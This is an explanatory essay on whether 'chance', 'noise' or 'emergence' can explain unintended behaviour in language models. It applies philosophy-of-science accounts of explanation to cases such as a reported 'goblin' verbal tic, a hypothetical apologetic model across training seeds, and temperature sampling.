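# Do "chance" and "emergence" explain unexplained behaviour in AI models?

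## What does it take to explain a behaviour and not just name it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes do things their developers did not intend and cannot explain. People often attribute such behaviour to chance, noise or "emergence". Philosophers of science have long debated when an answer like that explains a phenomenon and when it only names it, and much of their work applies to AI models with little change.

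A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The computation depends on the model's weights, which are often billions of adjustable numbers. Developers start with random weights and run a training procedure that gradually adjusts them to predict real text better. Further training steers the model towards answers that human raters or other programs score highly. The developers choose the data and the procedure, but nobody makes or inspects the individual adjustments, so a model can end up with a behaviour that nobody intended.

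Randomness enters during training and again when the model produces text. A computer generates its "random" choices from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same choices. The training seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the training data. After training, a program produces text by sampling, which means repeatedly drawing a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likelier tokens, and at temperature 0 the program always takes the most probable one. Even then, commercial services can return different answers to the same prompt, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out. Sampling has its own seed, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that lets a user set it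 for each request and get repeatable text above temperature 0.

### A model that kept mentioning goblins

In November 2025, ChatGPT users were complaining that the newly launched GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check the model for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen it mention goblins and gremlins a few times asked colleagues to add those words to the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Mentions of these creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, a few months later.

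OpenAI called the habit a tic, and Engadget called it an obsession in *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*. Neither name adds much to what the users had already noticed.

One can also describe the pattern. At the time, ChatGPT offered a choice of personalities, and the "Nerdy" one accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses did. This is a real finding, and it is enough to predict where goblins are likely to appear without knowing why.

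OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. But GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy personality, mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 had. A forecaster who knew only that goblins went with Nerdy would have bet wrongly that spring, expecting GPT-5.5 to mention them less.

To get this right, one needs to know what produced the habit. OpenAI traced it to reinforcement learning, in which a scoring program rewards some outputs over others. One reward signal was meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, this signal tended to score the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Mentions rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks the habit spread because some of the model's own outputs containing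 it were used as examples to copy in later training. A search of the example answers used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, which would explain why that model had the habit without the personality.

The evidence is good, but not quite experimental. OpenAI has since removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause, so the account includes no model trained without the signal. Because OpenAI made both changes, a later drop in goblin mentions would not by itself show how much each change contributed.

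### The dormitive virtue

The nominal fallacy is the mistake of treating a name as an explanation. Someone commits it when they attribute a bird's nest-building to "instinct" and think they have explained it. The most famous case comes from Molière's 1673 comedy *The Imaginary Invalid*, in which a panel of doctors asks a candidate why opium makes people sleep. He replies that it has a "dormitive virtue", whose nature is to make the senses drowsy, and the doctors applaud and admit him to the profession.

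What exactly is wrong with his answer? The philosopher Elanor Taylor, in *A Dormitive Virtue Puzzle*, sorts through several centuries of complaints. If the virtue is nothing more than opium's regular effect on people, the answer goes in a circle. Joseph Glanvill, writing in the 1660s about the claim that fire burns because of its heat, called it "an empty dry return to the Question". If the virtue is something over and above the effect, then it is mysterious, since nobody has any evidence of it apart from the sleeping. Either way the answer lacks the causal detail that a doctor would want, which is roughly that opium contains morphine, and that morphine resembles certain peptides the body makes for itself and binds to the opiate receptors in the brain. Nicolas Malebranche added that people who reason like the candidate end up giving fire a separate faculty for each thing it does. Nothing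 stops anyone from doing the same with a language model, one "tendency" per oddity. (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has brought much the same charge against "emergence".)

Still, the candidate's answer contains some information. David Lewis, in *Causal Explanation*, holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, and that this information can be slight or even negative. He imagines opium merchants who know that their product does nothing, so they watch their customers and secretly give a real sedative to anyone who takes it. The candidate's answer rules this story out, because if opium has a dormitive virtue, whatever puts people to sleep has something to do with the opium itself. Taylor similarly suggests that the answer at least directs us to the opium and away from the sleepers and their surroundings. She also observes that philosophers object less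 to such answers when the question is a comparison, as in "Laura fell asleep sooner than Sarah because Laura had taken opium, which has a dormitive virtue."

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce went further. According to Legg (1999), *Extension, intension and dormitive virtue*, he regarded the step from "opium puts people to sleep" to "opium has a power of putting people to sleep" as a crucial and mostly unnoticed part of working inference. This view is understandable, because once the unknown thing has a name, a chemist can look for it.

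The word "tic" has about this much content. Calling the goblins a tic of the model implies that users weren't prompting them by writing about goblins themselves, and that we should look for the cause in the model and its training. That was worth knowing in November 2025, but the investigation needed to go further.

### Laws, mechanisms and interventions

Philosophers call the fact to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. They disagree about how the two must be related.

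Carl Hempel's account, which dominated the discussion in the middle of the twentieth century, treats an explanation as an argument. As Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* lays it out, the explanandum must follow logically from true premises, and at least one of these must be a law of nature that the argument cannot do without. From Newton's laws, the masses of Mars and the sun, and the present position and velocity of each, one can derive where Mars will be at a later date. The derivation shows that the outcome was to be expected, and for Hempel this is what it is to understand it. (He had a looser version for laws that give only probabilities.)

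But many derivations of this form explain nothing. We can derive a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, but the shadow is not why the pole is that high. Similarly, no man who regularly takes birth control pills gets pregnant, so we can derive that a particular man who takes them won't, but the pills are not the reason. Most philosophers conclude that Hempel's account leaves out causes, or at least that it needs a better account of them than regularity can provide. The goblin forecast had a similar weakness, because it relied on a regularity that held only as long as OpenAI did not change certain other things.

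Mechanistic accounts focus on causes. A mechanism is a set of parts whose organised interactions produce the thing being explained, as ion channels opening and closing in a cell membrane produce a nerve impulse. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how neural networks work internally, seeks explanations of this kind. They doubt that there is one correct way to divide a network into parts. Which division is useful depends on the goal, such as controlling outputs or detecting deception. By the mechanistic standard, OpenAI's goblin account gives the habit's history but not its mechanism, because it identifies the training signal that instilled the habit but not which parts of the network now raise the probability of "goblin".

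James Woodward's interventionist account sets a different requirement. On this account, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) defines it, C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probability of E. An intervention is a manipulation that can affect E only through C, and the standard example is a randomised experiment. A good explanation therefore lets us work out what would have happened under other conditions, and a factor that passes the test is called a difference-maker. The man's pills fail the test because taking them away would change nothing. The rooster in Carl Craver's *When mechanistic models explain* also fails, because its daily rhythm predicts the sunrise but keeping it asleep would not delay the dawn.

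Such causal claims also hold only within a range of conditions. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks. Likewise, a claim about a model may hold for one set of prompts or training conditions and fail outside it.

These accounts are less opposed than they look, since knowing a mechanism is a very good way to predict what would happen if one interfered with it. But for AI models the interventionist test is often the easiest to apply. A developer can change a prompt or a sampling seed and rerun the model within minutes. Changing a reward signal and retraining the model costs far more, which is one reason explanations of training tend to rest on weaker evidence than explanations of single outputs.

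### Placeholders that people mark and placeholders they forget

Very few explanations are complete when first offered. Craver uses the term "mechanism sketch" for a description that includes some of the parts and leaves gaps. Scientists sometimes mark the gaps openly with a question mark or an empty box, and sometimes cover them with what he calls filler terms, verbs such as "activate", "encode", "process" or "represent", which indicate that something happens at a certain point but give no detail about what. Craver considers these terms harmless when they are acknowledged placeholders for future work, or when scientists can already replace them with something they understand, as with "coding" in DNA. They do harm when people forget that they were provisional and so have, in his words, "only an illusion of understanding".

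His main example is the set of equations that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952 for the nerve impulse in the squid's giant axon. Researchers could use the equations to derive electrical features of many kinds of neuron in many species, but Hodgkin and Huxley insisted that they had not explained the impulse. Their model included changes in the cell membrane but not the molecular mechanisms that produced them. Later researchers knew what was missing and gradually worked it out.

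Craver thinks that, other things equal, more of the relevant detail makes for a better explanation. Michael Strevens, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also covers, would leave out every detail that makes no difference to what is being explained. An explanation of why a window broke, for example, can omit the path of each splinter. The question of how much to include is a practical one for language models, because the complete detail is available. Anyone who has the weights can write down every multiplication that led to the word "goblin" and still not understand why the model produced it. Craver himself accepts that an ideally complete description would be useless to human beings, who cannot keep track of so many interactions at once.

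### Why this and not that?

Which details are relevant depends on the question, and why-questions are often vaguer than they seem. Bas van Fraassen's example is "Why is this conductor warped?" The questioner may want to know why this conductor is warped and another is not, or why it is warped now when it used to be straight. Lewis gives a similar explanation of his 1979 visit to Melbourne. He went there rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good philosophy and plenty of trains was also among the causes of the trip, but it would have been among the causes of a trip to Oxford too. So a description of what needs explaining is only exact once it includes the alternative.

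The goblins raise several such questions. One is why Nerdy responses mentioned them so much more than one would expect from a playful style, and the reward signal explains that. Another is why other responses mentioned them too. The reward signal alone doesn't explain this, because it applied only under the Nerdy prompt, as OpenAI acknowledges before presenting evidence that the habit had spread. A third is why the creatures were goblins and not robots or wizards. OpenAI can't answer this, because it found that the signal favoured creatures but not why. Finally, if one run of a prompt produces a goblin and a second run does not, the difference may be due only to sampling.

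Whether the training seed helps explain a difference between models depends on which behaviour is compared. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) compares models that differ in two things the seed controls, their random initial weights and the order of their training data. The study found that neither factor affected accuracy on the familiar kind of data, but both affected what the same models did with unfamiliar data, and to a similar degree.

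How much the random seed matters also varies with model size. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how far apart the next-token probabilities are in models that differ only in their seed. These probabilities converged early in training and then diverged. They converged again later in the larger models, but never did in the smaller ones. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs, with ten seeds at each of five model sizes, and reports that training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, with a few outliers.

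Saying "it was the seed" explains a little about one of those outliers. It implies that the same recipe with another seed would probably have turned out differently, which anyone with enough computing power can check. It also rules out a fault in the recipe that would spoil every run. It doesn't explain how that particular seed led to that particular result. If we attribute a behaviour to "chance", "noise" or "emergence", we should likewise be able to say what would have made the behaviour different or less likely, and which other causes the label rules out.

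## Can chance explain why one particular thing happened?

Suppose a developer trains the same language model 100 times, changing only the training seed. In 30 of the runs, the finished model habitually apologises for correct answers. Someone picks one of those 30 models and asks why it apologises. A colleague answers that it was chance, because this training recipe produces an apologetic model about 30% of the time.

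Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether an answer like this explains anything. They disagree about whether the probability has to be high and whether a probability can explain a single event at all. Most of their examples involve coins, infections and radioactive atoms, but the arguments also apply to training runs.

### Hempel's demand for high probability

Hempel thought a probability could explain a single event as long as it was high. His inductive-statistical model loosens his account to cover laws that give only probabilities. Suppose John Jones has a streptococcus infection, takes penicillin and recovers quickly, as almost all patients with such infections do when given the drug. We can't deduce from this that Jones would recover quickly, but we had good grounds to expect it, and Hempel counts that as an explanation. If penicillin rarely worked, then on his view Jones's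 taking it would not explain his recovery. The colleague's answer fails Hempel's test because a 0.3 probability of apologising is a reason to expect that the model won't apologise.

Hempel's original account allowed irrelevant facts, such as the man's birth control pills, to count as explanatory, and this model does too. In *Statistical Explanation*, Salmon describes a man who takes vitamin C and gets over his cold within a week. Almost everyone with a cold recovers within a week, with or without vitamin C.

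Improbable events are harder to explain. Railton (1978), in *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, imagines a random wheel of fortune with 99 red stops and one black one. Hempel can explain why the wheel stopped on red but not why it stopped on black, although the same process produces both results. He can never explain why the wheel stopped exactly where it did, because each stop has a probability of only 1%. Mellor (1976), in *Probable Explanation*, accepts most of the criticisms of Hempel but still holds that an explanation must make what it explains probable. He gives the example of getting at least one tail in ten tosses of a fair coin, which is almost certain. The high probability does seem to explain that result, but the example doesn't show that a low probability can never explain one.

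Hempel also had to deal with the fact that an event belongs to many classes, with a different probability in each. In Railton's illustration, 99% of people with infectious mononucleosis develop swollen lymph glands, so we should expect Jones to develop them if he catches it. But suppose he has had the disease before without swelling, and that such people have a 90% probability of no swelling the next time. We then have two arguments with true premises, one for expecting swelling and one for expecting none. Hempel chose between such arguments with his requirement of maximal specificity, which is roughly that we must assign each case to the narrowest class our present knowledge allows, if the probability in that class differs from the probability in the broader one.

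Now suppose the developer notices in the training logs that the seed affected where a batch of customer-service transcripts came in the training data.

| Position of the transcripts | Runs | Apologetic models | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end | 40 | 28 | 0.70 |
| Earlier | 60 | 2 | 0.03 |
| All runs | 100 | 30 | 0.30 |

The figure of 0.3 is an average of two very different rates. Under the requirement of maximal specificity, we can't use it for a run whose data order we know. The requirement did allow its use before the developer read the logs, because nobody knew of a narrower class then.

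Hempel accepted that whether a statistical explanation is acceptable depends on what people know at the time, which has odd results. For example, 12 models had the transcripts at the end and still don't apologise. Before anyone read the logs, the probability that each would not apologise was 0.7, so we had an explanation if 0.7 counts as high. Once people had read the logs, the probability was 0.3 and we no longer had an explanation, though nothing about the models or their training had changed.

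### Salmon's relevant differences

Salmon asks whether a fact changes the probability of an outcome, and drops the requirement that the probability be high. He calls a property C statistically relevant to an outcome B within a class A if the probability of B among the A's that have C differs from its probability among all the A's. Vitamin C is not relevant in this sense, but the position of the transcripts is, because it changes the probability of an apologetic model from 0.3 to either 0.7 or 0.03.

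On the statistical-relevance model, we explain an event by giving its overall probability, dividing the class of cases into groups with different probabilities, and identifying which group our case is in. We would explain the apologetic model by saying that 30% of runs produce one, that the rate is 70% when the transcripts come at the end and 3% when they come earlier, and that in this run they came at the end.

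Ideally, the groups are homogeneous. A group is homogeneous for an outcome if no one could, even in principle, divide it into parts with different probabilities of that outcome without already knowing which members have it. The last condition is needed because we could otherwise sort the runs perfectly by checking whether each finished model writes "sorry" after correct answers, which is the behaviour we are trying to explain.

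Salmon also wants each class to be as broad as possible while remaining homogeneous. The developer should not split the runs by the day of the week they started, because that would tell us nothing and leave fewer runs from which to estimate each rate. The vitamin C explanation makes this mistake, because people who take vitamin C for their colds are too narrow a class. Hempel's requirement doesn't catch the mistake because it only rules out classes that are too broad.

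We can even measure how far a class is from being homogeneous. Salmon gives each member the probability of its own group, takes the squared difference from the overall probability, averages these over all the members and multiplies by 4, so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. For the training runs this gives

4 × [0.4 × (0.70 − 0.30)² + 0.6 × (0.03 − 0.30)²] ≈ 0.43

if the two groups are themselves homogeneous. If some further factor separated all 30 apologetic models from the other 70, the result would be 0.84. By this measure, the position of the transcripts gets us about halfway to a perfect sorting.

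The two groups are probably not homogeneous, though, because the 40 runs with the transcripts at the end still differ in their initial weights. Salmon calls a class epistemically homogeneous when we know or suspect that some further division matters but can't say which. A class is practically homogeneous when we know which factors matter but measuring them would be too much trouble, as with the exact speed and angle of a tossed coin. He thinks physics gives us strong reason to believe that the atoms of a radioactive isotope form a truly homogeneous class, whereas training runs are at best epistemically homogeneous.

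The most disputed part of Salmon's model of explanation is its treatment of unlikely outcomes. Salmon describes a game with two bent pennies, one of which lands heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. The players use them equally often, so the overall probability of heads is one half. Suppose a toss comes up heads, and the players had used the penny that favours tails. Salmon holds that the choice of penny explains the result, even though it lowers the probability of heads from 0.5 to 0.1. If no other circumstance makes a difference, there is nothing more to find out. The two apologetic models among the 60 are a similar case, but there may well be more to find out about them, and the developer would be right to look.

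A more serious objection is that statistics alone do not tell us what causes what. A falling barometer is statistically relevant to storms but doesn't cause them. Salmon answers that once we know the air pressure has dropped across the whole area, the barometer reading makes no further difference to the probability of a storm, so it isn't part of the explanation. This works for barometers, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, different causal arrangements can produce the same pattern of relevance. If B causes both A and C, for instance, the statistics can be the same as if A caused B and B caused C. Salmon himself later gave up trying to define explanation in purely statistical terms. The developer can at least run an experiment, moving the transcripts to the end in a new set of runs and checking whether the rate of apologetic models goes up.

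### Railton's uranium atom

Railton wanted explanations by chance to be true or false regardless of what anyone knows. His main example is a single nucleus of uranium-238 that emits an alpha particle. Such nuclei last 6.5 billion years on average, so the probability that a given one will decay within a year is about 1 in 6.5 billion.

In Railton's deductive-nomological-probabilistic model, we first derive a probability from a physical theory. According to classical physics, the alpha particle has too little energy to get past the barrier around the nucleus, but quantum mechanics gives it a small probability of passing through. From this we can derive a law that every undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus has a probability of 1 − e^(−λt) of decaying within any period of length t, where λ is a constant for uranium-238. We then add that the nucleus in question was an undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus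 and deduce that it had this probability of decaying. Finally, in what Railton calls a parenthetic addendum, we note that it did decay.

Every step before the addendum is a deduction, so the explanation works equally well whether the probability is high or low. It shows that the decay was physically possible, how likely it was and why, and that it happened. It doesn't show that the decay had to happen or that we should have expected it, since neither is true.

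Railton also has a good account of what goes wrong with averages. He imagines that uranium-238 nuclei come in two undiscovered kinds with different probabilities of decay. The accepted law would still predict the behaviour of large samples, but it would give every nucleus a probability that none of them has. For Hempel, such a law is not specific enough once we know about the two kinds. For Railton, it was false all along. Likewise, 0.3 may be a good forecast of how many of the next 100 runs will produce an apologetic model, but it was never the right probability for a run with a settled data order. (It is the right probability for a run whose order the computer has yet to draw.)

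This strictness limits Railton's model to processes that really are random. The probabilities we use for coin tosses, weather forecasts and life insurance may only reflect our ignorance of the starting conditions. Railton accepts that his model would not apply to them in that case: "if something does not happen by chance, it cannot be explained by chance." Training runs may also be outside its scope, if repeating one with the same seed and settings would produce the same AI model.

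One may also doubt that the addendum explains anything. The deduction explains why the nucleus had a certain probability of decaying, and the addendum only repeats that it decayed, which is what we wanted to explain. Railton replies that we learn from the addendum that the decay came about by that possibility being realised, and that we can then explain other things, such as a mark that the particle left on a photographic plate. But we can use the decay to explain the mark without having explained the decay.

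### Does the probability or the setup do the explaining?

In *There is no such thing as a statistical explanation*, Woodward (2025) concludes that theories like quantum mechanics explain probabilities and not individual outcomes. His usual test is whether changing the supposed explanation would have changed the result. A different barrier around a nucleus would change the probability of a particle getting through, so the barrier helps explain that probability. But if the probability had been different, a particular nucleus that decayed might or might not have stayed intact, whatever the new value. The probability therefore fails the test as an explanation of that decay.

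Woodward thinks single events can still be explained when chance is involved. Paresis, a brain disease, develops only in people with untreated syphilis, and only in a minority of them, say a quarter. If Jones has paresis, his syphilis explains it, because he would not have developed it without syphilis. We can say this without knowing the proportion. If Smith has untreated syphilis and doesn't develop paresis, the syphilis doesn't explain why he didn't, even though that was the more likely outcome. Hempel's model gives the wrong answer for both men, while Salmon's treats both outcomes as explained.

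If something else can also cause paresis, we can't be sure that Jones would have stayed healthy without syphilis, so we can't conclude that syphilis explains his paresis. The apologetic models are like this, because two of them appeared without the transcripts at the end. By Woodward's test, the position of the transcripts explains why the rate is 70% in one group and 3% in the other. But for any one of the 28 models, we can only say that the position is very probably the explanation. If the 3% rate also applies to the 70% group, one or two of the 28 would have apologised anyway.

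Woodward argues that the overwhelming probability of melting does not explain why an ice cube melts in warm water, a view many people will find strange. He says it doesn't help someone puzzled by a melting ice cube to hear that practically all ice cubes do the same. It would help them to learn what the melting depends on, which physics shows in explaining why melting is so probable.

This is a fair reply, but his treatment of paresis creates a difficulty for what he says about atoms. Salmon imagines an alloy of uranium and stable lead in which one atom decays. If that atom had been lead, it would not have decayed. By the reasoning applied to Jones, its being uranium should then at least partly explain the decay, even though its probability of decaying does not.

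Hicks and Wilson (2021) hold this kind of view in *How chance explains*. They distinguish the outcome from the chance setup, meaning the conditions that fix the probabilities, such as a fair die and the way someone rolls it. On their mediator view, the setup explains the outcome, and the chance explains why the setup does so. Their example is an atom of bohrium, an element with a half-life of about a minute, that decays half a minute after someone isolates it. On their view, the atom's preparation in this unstable state explains the decay. The chance of decay connects the preparation to the decay, much as a law of nature connects a cause to its effect, and is not a further cause.

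People who deny that chances help explain events have two main arguments. The first is that causes are events that happen at a place and a time, and a chance is not an event. The second is that the chance depends on the setup, so if the chance also explained the outcome, the setup would explain it twice, once directly and once through the chance.

Hicks and Wilson call explanations that appeal to chance partial, because a full one would guarantee the outcome. If the process is deterministic at some lower level, an account at that level is the full explanation; otherwise, there is only the partial one. They admit that this is partly a choice of words, since one could also call an explanation full when nobody can add to it.

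The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer objects to leaving laws out of explanations in this way. When physicists fire a laser at two slits and an interference pattern appears on a screen, understanding the pattern requires knowing the laws of quantum mechanics as well as knowing that they fired the laser. Hicks and Wilson agree that understanding requires the laws and the chances, but they say these explain how the cause led to the effect, which is a separate question from why the effect occurred. So they would say that training with the transcripts at the end partly explains why the model apologises, and that the figure of 0.7 shows why this counts as an explanation.

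### Do high probabilities explain better?

One can accept that low probabilities explain outcomes and still think that high ones explain them better. Strevens (2000) defends this view in *Do Large Probabilities Explain Better?* by looking at physicists' explanations in statistical physics. Woodward reconstructs the argument with a gas confined to one part of a box by a partition. According to statistical mechanics, the gas is almost certain to spread out when someone removes the partition, and when it does, we count this in favour of the theory. The theory also allows a minute probability that the gas will stay where it is. If low probabilities explained as well as high ones, the theory would explain that outcome equally well and we ought to count it in the theory's favour too, but we would actually count it against the theory.

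In *A Defense of Low-Probability Scientific Explanations*, Clatterbuck (2020) replies that biology is a better test. In the textbook version of Mendel's theory of inheritance, two brown-eyed parents who each carry the gene for blue eyes have a one in four chance of having a blue-eyed child. She argues that biologists preferred theories like this one because their probabilities were correct, whether or not they were high.

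Woodward thinks both sides go wrong by tying evidence too closely to explanation. Suppose we think a coin lands heads 70% of the time, and it lands heads exactly 700 times in 1,000 tosses. We could hardly ask for better evidence, even though the probability of getting exactly 700 was less than 3%. We accept the hypothesis because it fits the frequencies, without first deciding whether it explains them. Defenders of high probabilities can say that the hypothesis explains why the result was somewhere near 700, which was very likely. But they would need a rule for choosing the range, because any result falls within some range wide enough to be likely.

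The training runs support Clatterbuck on the choice between theories. When the developer took the position of the transcripts into account, the probability went up for 28 of the 30 apologetic models and down for the other two. The new figures are better for all 30 because they are closer to the truth. Still, most people will feel that the 28 are better explained than the two. Hicks and Wilson suggest this is because a low chance may explain why something happened but not why it happened instead of something else.

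### Why this outcome and not the other?

If someone rolls a fair die and gets a five, we can ask why it landed on five at all. Part of the answer is that someone rolled it and one of its faces is a five. We can also ask why it landed on five rather than two. The roll of a fair die doesn't explain this, because there would have been the same roll of a fair die if it had landed on two.

Hicks and Wilson use this distinction to defend the most surprising consequence of their view. Suppose a sample of bohrium is still intact after several hours. Their view implies that the setup explains this, even though it made decay nearly certain. They say the setup explains why the sample stayed intact only in the sense that it made this outcome possible. It doesn't explain why the sample stayed intact rather than decaying, and they argue that when a process really is a matter of chance, there is often no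 explanation of why one outcome happened rather than another.

The defence works better for dice than for bohrium. A die that doesn't land on five can land in five other ways, but a bohrium sample can only decay or stay intact, which makes the two questions harder to separate. In such a case, perhaps the setup explains only why there was any outcome at all.

The second question may have no answer because we can explain a difference only by pointing to something else that differs. If two uranium atoms are alike in every relevant way and only one decays today, there is no other difference to point to.

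The same goes for a single atom at different moments. Salmon notes that an alpha particle in a uranium nucleus strikes the barrier about 10²¹ times a second, and each time its probability of getting through is about 1 in 10³⁸. Over billions of years it is likely to escape, so we can explain why it gets out eventually. But if we ask why it escaped on this strike and not the one before, we can only answer that each strike had the same tiny probability of success. Railton says that anyone who insists on a further reason is asking for "chances without chance".

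For training runs, the answer depends on which runs we compare. If the transcripts came at the end of one run and earlier in another, and only the first model apologises, their position probably explains the difference. If they came at the end of both runs and still only one model apologises, their position can't explain the difference. "Chance" would then be the final answer only if no other difference between the runs mattered. But the two models started from different weights, so we have no reason to believe that, and there is probably an explanation that nobody has found.

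### What a chance claim has to supply

The colleague who attributed the apologetic model to chance could still turn that claim into an explanation. They would have to specify the setup, give the probability that it produces such a model, and give reasons to think no other factor matters.

We can't tell whether the probability is correct without knowing the setup. It is about 0.3 for a run with a randomly chosen seed and about 0.7 for a run with the transcripts at the end. A developer who knows the setup also knows what to change to get fewer apologetic models.

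The probability has to come from a theory or from repeated trials. One apologetic model shows that the recipe can produce such models but gives very little evidence of how often it does. Even 28 apologetic models out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 80%.

The hardest part is showing that nothing else matters. For uranium, quantum mechanics gives us reason to believe that no hidden difference separates the atoms that decay today from the ones that don't. Nobody has a comparable theory of how language models learn, so the developer has to think of factors that might matter, such as the initial weights or the order of the rest of the data, and vary them to see whether the rate changes. The more factors the developer has tested without finding a difference, the better the grounds for calling the rest chance. The colleague had tested none of them, and a look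 at the training logs was enough to show that 0.3 was the wrong figure for the model in question.

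## Is the randomness in a language model real chance or missing information?

Railton held that we can explain something by chance only if it really happens by chance. That seems to rule out chance as an explanation for most of what language models write, because the programs that run them are deterministic, including the part that makes the "random" choices.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, use the example of a model that handles complaints. A customer writes about a refund, and the model can look up the order, escalate the case to a person, ask for clarification or deny the request. (To keep the arithmetic short, they treat each action as one token.) The model gives each action a raw score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

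p_i = e^(z_i/T) / (e^(z_1/T) + … + e^(z_n/T))

Here z_i is the score of token i, n is the number of possible tokens and T is the temperature.

| Action | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | At T = 1 | At T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

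To choose an action, the program lays the probabilities end to end along a line from 0 to 1 and draws a number in that range. At a temperature of 1, looking up the order covers 0 to 0.637 and escalating the case covers 0.637 to 0.839, so the model escalates the case if the program draws 0.75. The same draw would have led it to look up the order at a temperature of 0.5 and to ask for clarification at a temperature of 2.

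The 0.75 comes from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a long list of numbers with no obvious pattern. Suppose two copies of a model have the same weights, input and generator state. If they also carry out the arithmetic in the same way, they compute the same probabilities, draw the same number and pick the same token. The same happens at each later token, so the two copies produce identical text. Hydari and Iqbal supply a script that lets anyone try this with two copies of GPT-2, a small early model from OpenAI.

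The model had a probability of about 0.2 of escalating the complaint, but given the state of the random number generator when it did so, it could not have done anything else.

### Chance as ignorance

In *Essay on probabilities*, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the position of everything at one instant. It could calculate the whole past and future, so nothing would be uncertain to it. In a 1783 memoir, which Today in Science History quotes, he wrote that the word "chance" expresses "only our ignorance of the causes" of what we observe.

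Laplace's best example is a comet. In 1456 its long tail terrified Europe, where people took comets as signs of heaven's anger. Edmond Halley later recognised the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 as one comet that kept returning, and predicted when it would next come back. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a comet's, and that the path looks haphazard only because we know less about it.

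An engineer who has a language model's weights, its input and the state of the random number generator can work out what the model will write by running it, so the prediction doesn't require a vast intelligence.

Many philosophers agree with Laplace about deterministic systems. They use "chance" for a probability that depends on how the world is, not on what anyone knows, and they deny that a deterministic world contains any chances between 0 and 1. Jonathan Schaffer defends this view in *Deterministic Chance?* (2007). He argues that chance must be connected in certain ways to possibility, reasonable belief and other things, and that in a deterministic world only chances of 0 and 1 can meet these requirements.

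The complaint case shows the problem. If an event has some chance of happening, it should be possible given the laws of nature and everything that has happened so far. But once the generator is in the state that yields 0.75, it isn't possible for the model to look up the order. Also, someone who knows the chance of an event should normally be exactly that confident that it will happen, whatever else they know about the past. But an engineer who has looked at the generator is rightly certain that the model will escalate the case. On this view, the chance of escalation was 1 all along, and 0.202 is a sensible degree of confidence for people who haven't looked.

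### Chances in a deterministic system

Nina Emery, in *Chance, Possibility, and Explanation*, argues that deterministic systems can have real chances. She imagines a physicist in a deterministic world who keeps putting ice cubes into lukewarm water. They melt every time, although the laws of that world also allow a few arrangements of the particles from which the ice would grow while the water around it boiled. Physicists normally explain why nobody sees this by saying that it is extremely unlikely. That probability can't just describe our ignorance, because our ignorance doesn't affect whether ice melts. Emery concludes that if a probability explains how often something happens, it is a chance.

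One can object that the exact starting arrangement of the particles in each glass explains the melting better than the probability does, since each of those arrangements led to melting. Emery accepts that this is also an explanation, but she points out that an event can have more than one, and her argument doesn't require the probability to be the best of them.

She also questions the argument from possibility, in which her opponents ask what is possible given the exact position and motion of every particle in the past. We have no more access to those details than to tomorrow's events. And if relativity shows that the future is as real as the past, as she thinks, it is hard to say why we should hold the past fixed but not the future. If we held both fixed, nothing would have a chance between 0 and 1, not even the behaviour of atoms in quantum physics.

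Even if chances can be relative to a rough description of a system, Emery's test rules out making them relative to whatever one person happens to know. A physicist might expect most of the atoms in her experiment to swing upwards, unaware that someone turned her magnets round during the night. If most of them went up anyway, her expectation would not explain why.

The figure of 0.202 passes the test. If the shop runs the same complaint 1,000 times with a fresh sampling seed each time, the model will escalate it about 200 times, and the figure explains why the count is not 20 or 900. We also know this probability better than most, because the program calculates the model's probabilities before it picks each token. With a bent coin, we have to toss it to find out how often it lands heads.

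A deterministic generator can produce such steady proportions for much the same reason as a coin. According to Emery's *Chance and Determinism*, the starting conditions that lead to heads and to tails are so evenly mixed that about half of any ordinary range of them leads to heads. Programmers design generators to scatter their numbers evenly, so that almost any normal way of choosing seeds gives each stretch of the line its proper share of the numbers.

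Emery (2012), in *Chance, Indeterminacy, and Explanation*, describes a case even closer to a commercial chatbot. In a deterministic version of the magnet experiment, a hidden feature determines which way each atom goes, and the physicist cannot find out which atoms have it. Similarly, an AI company's customers usually cannot inspect the generator, although the company can.

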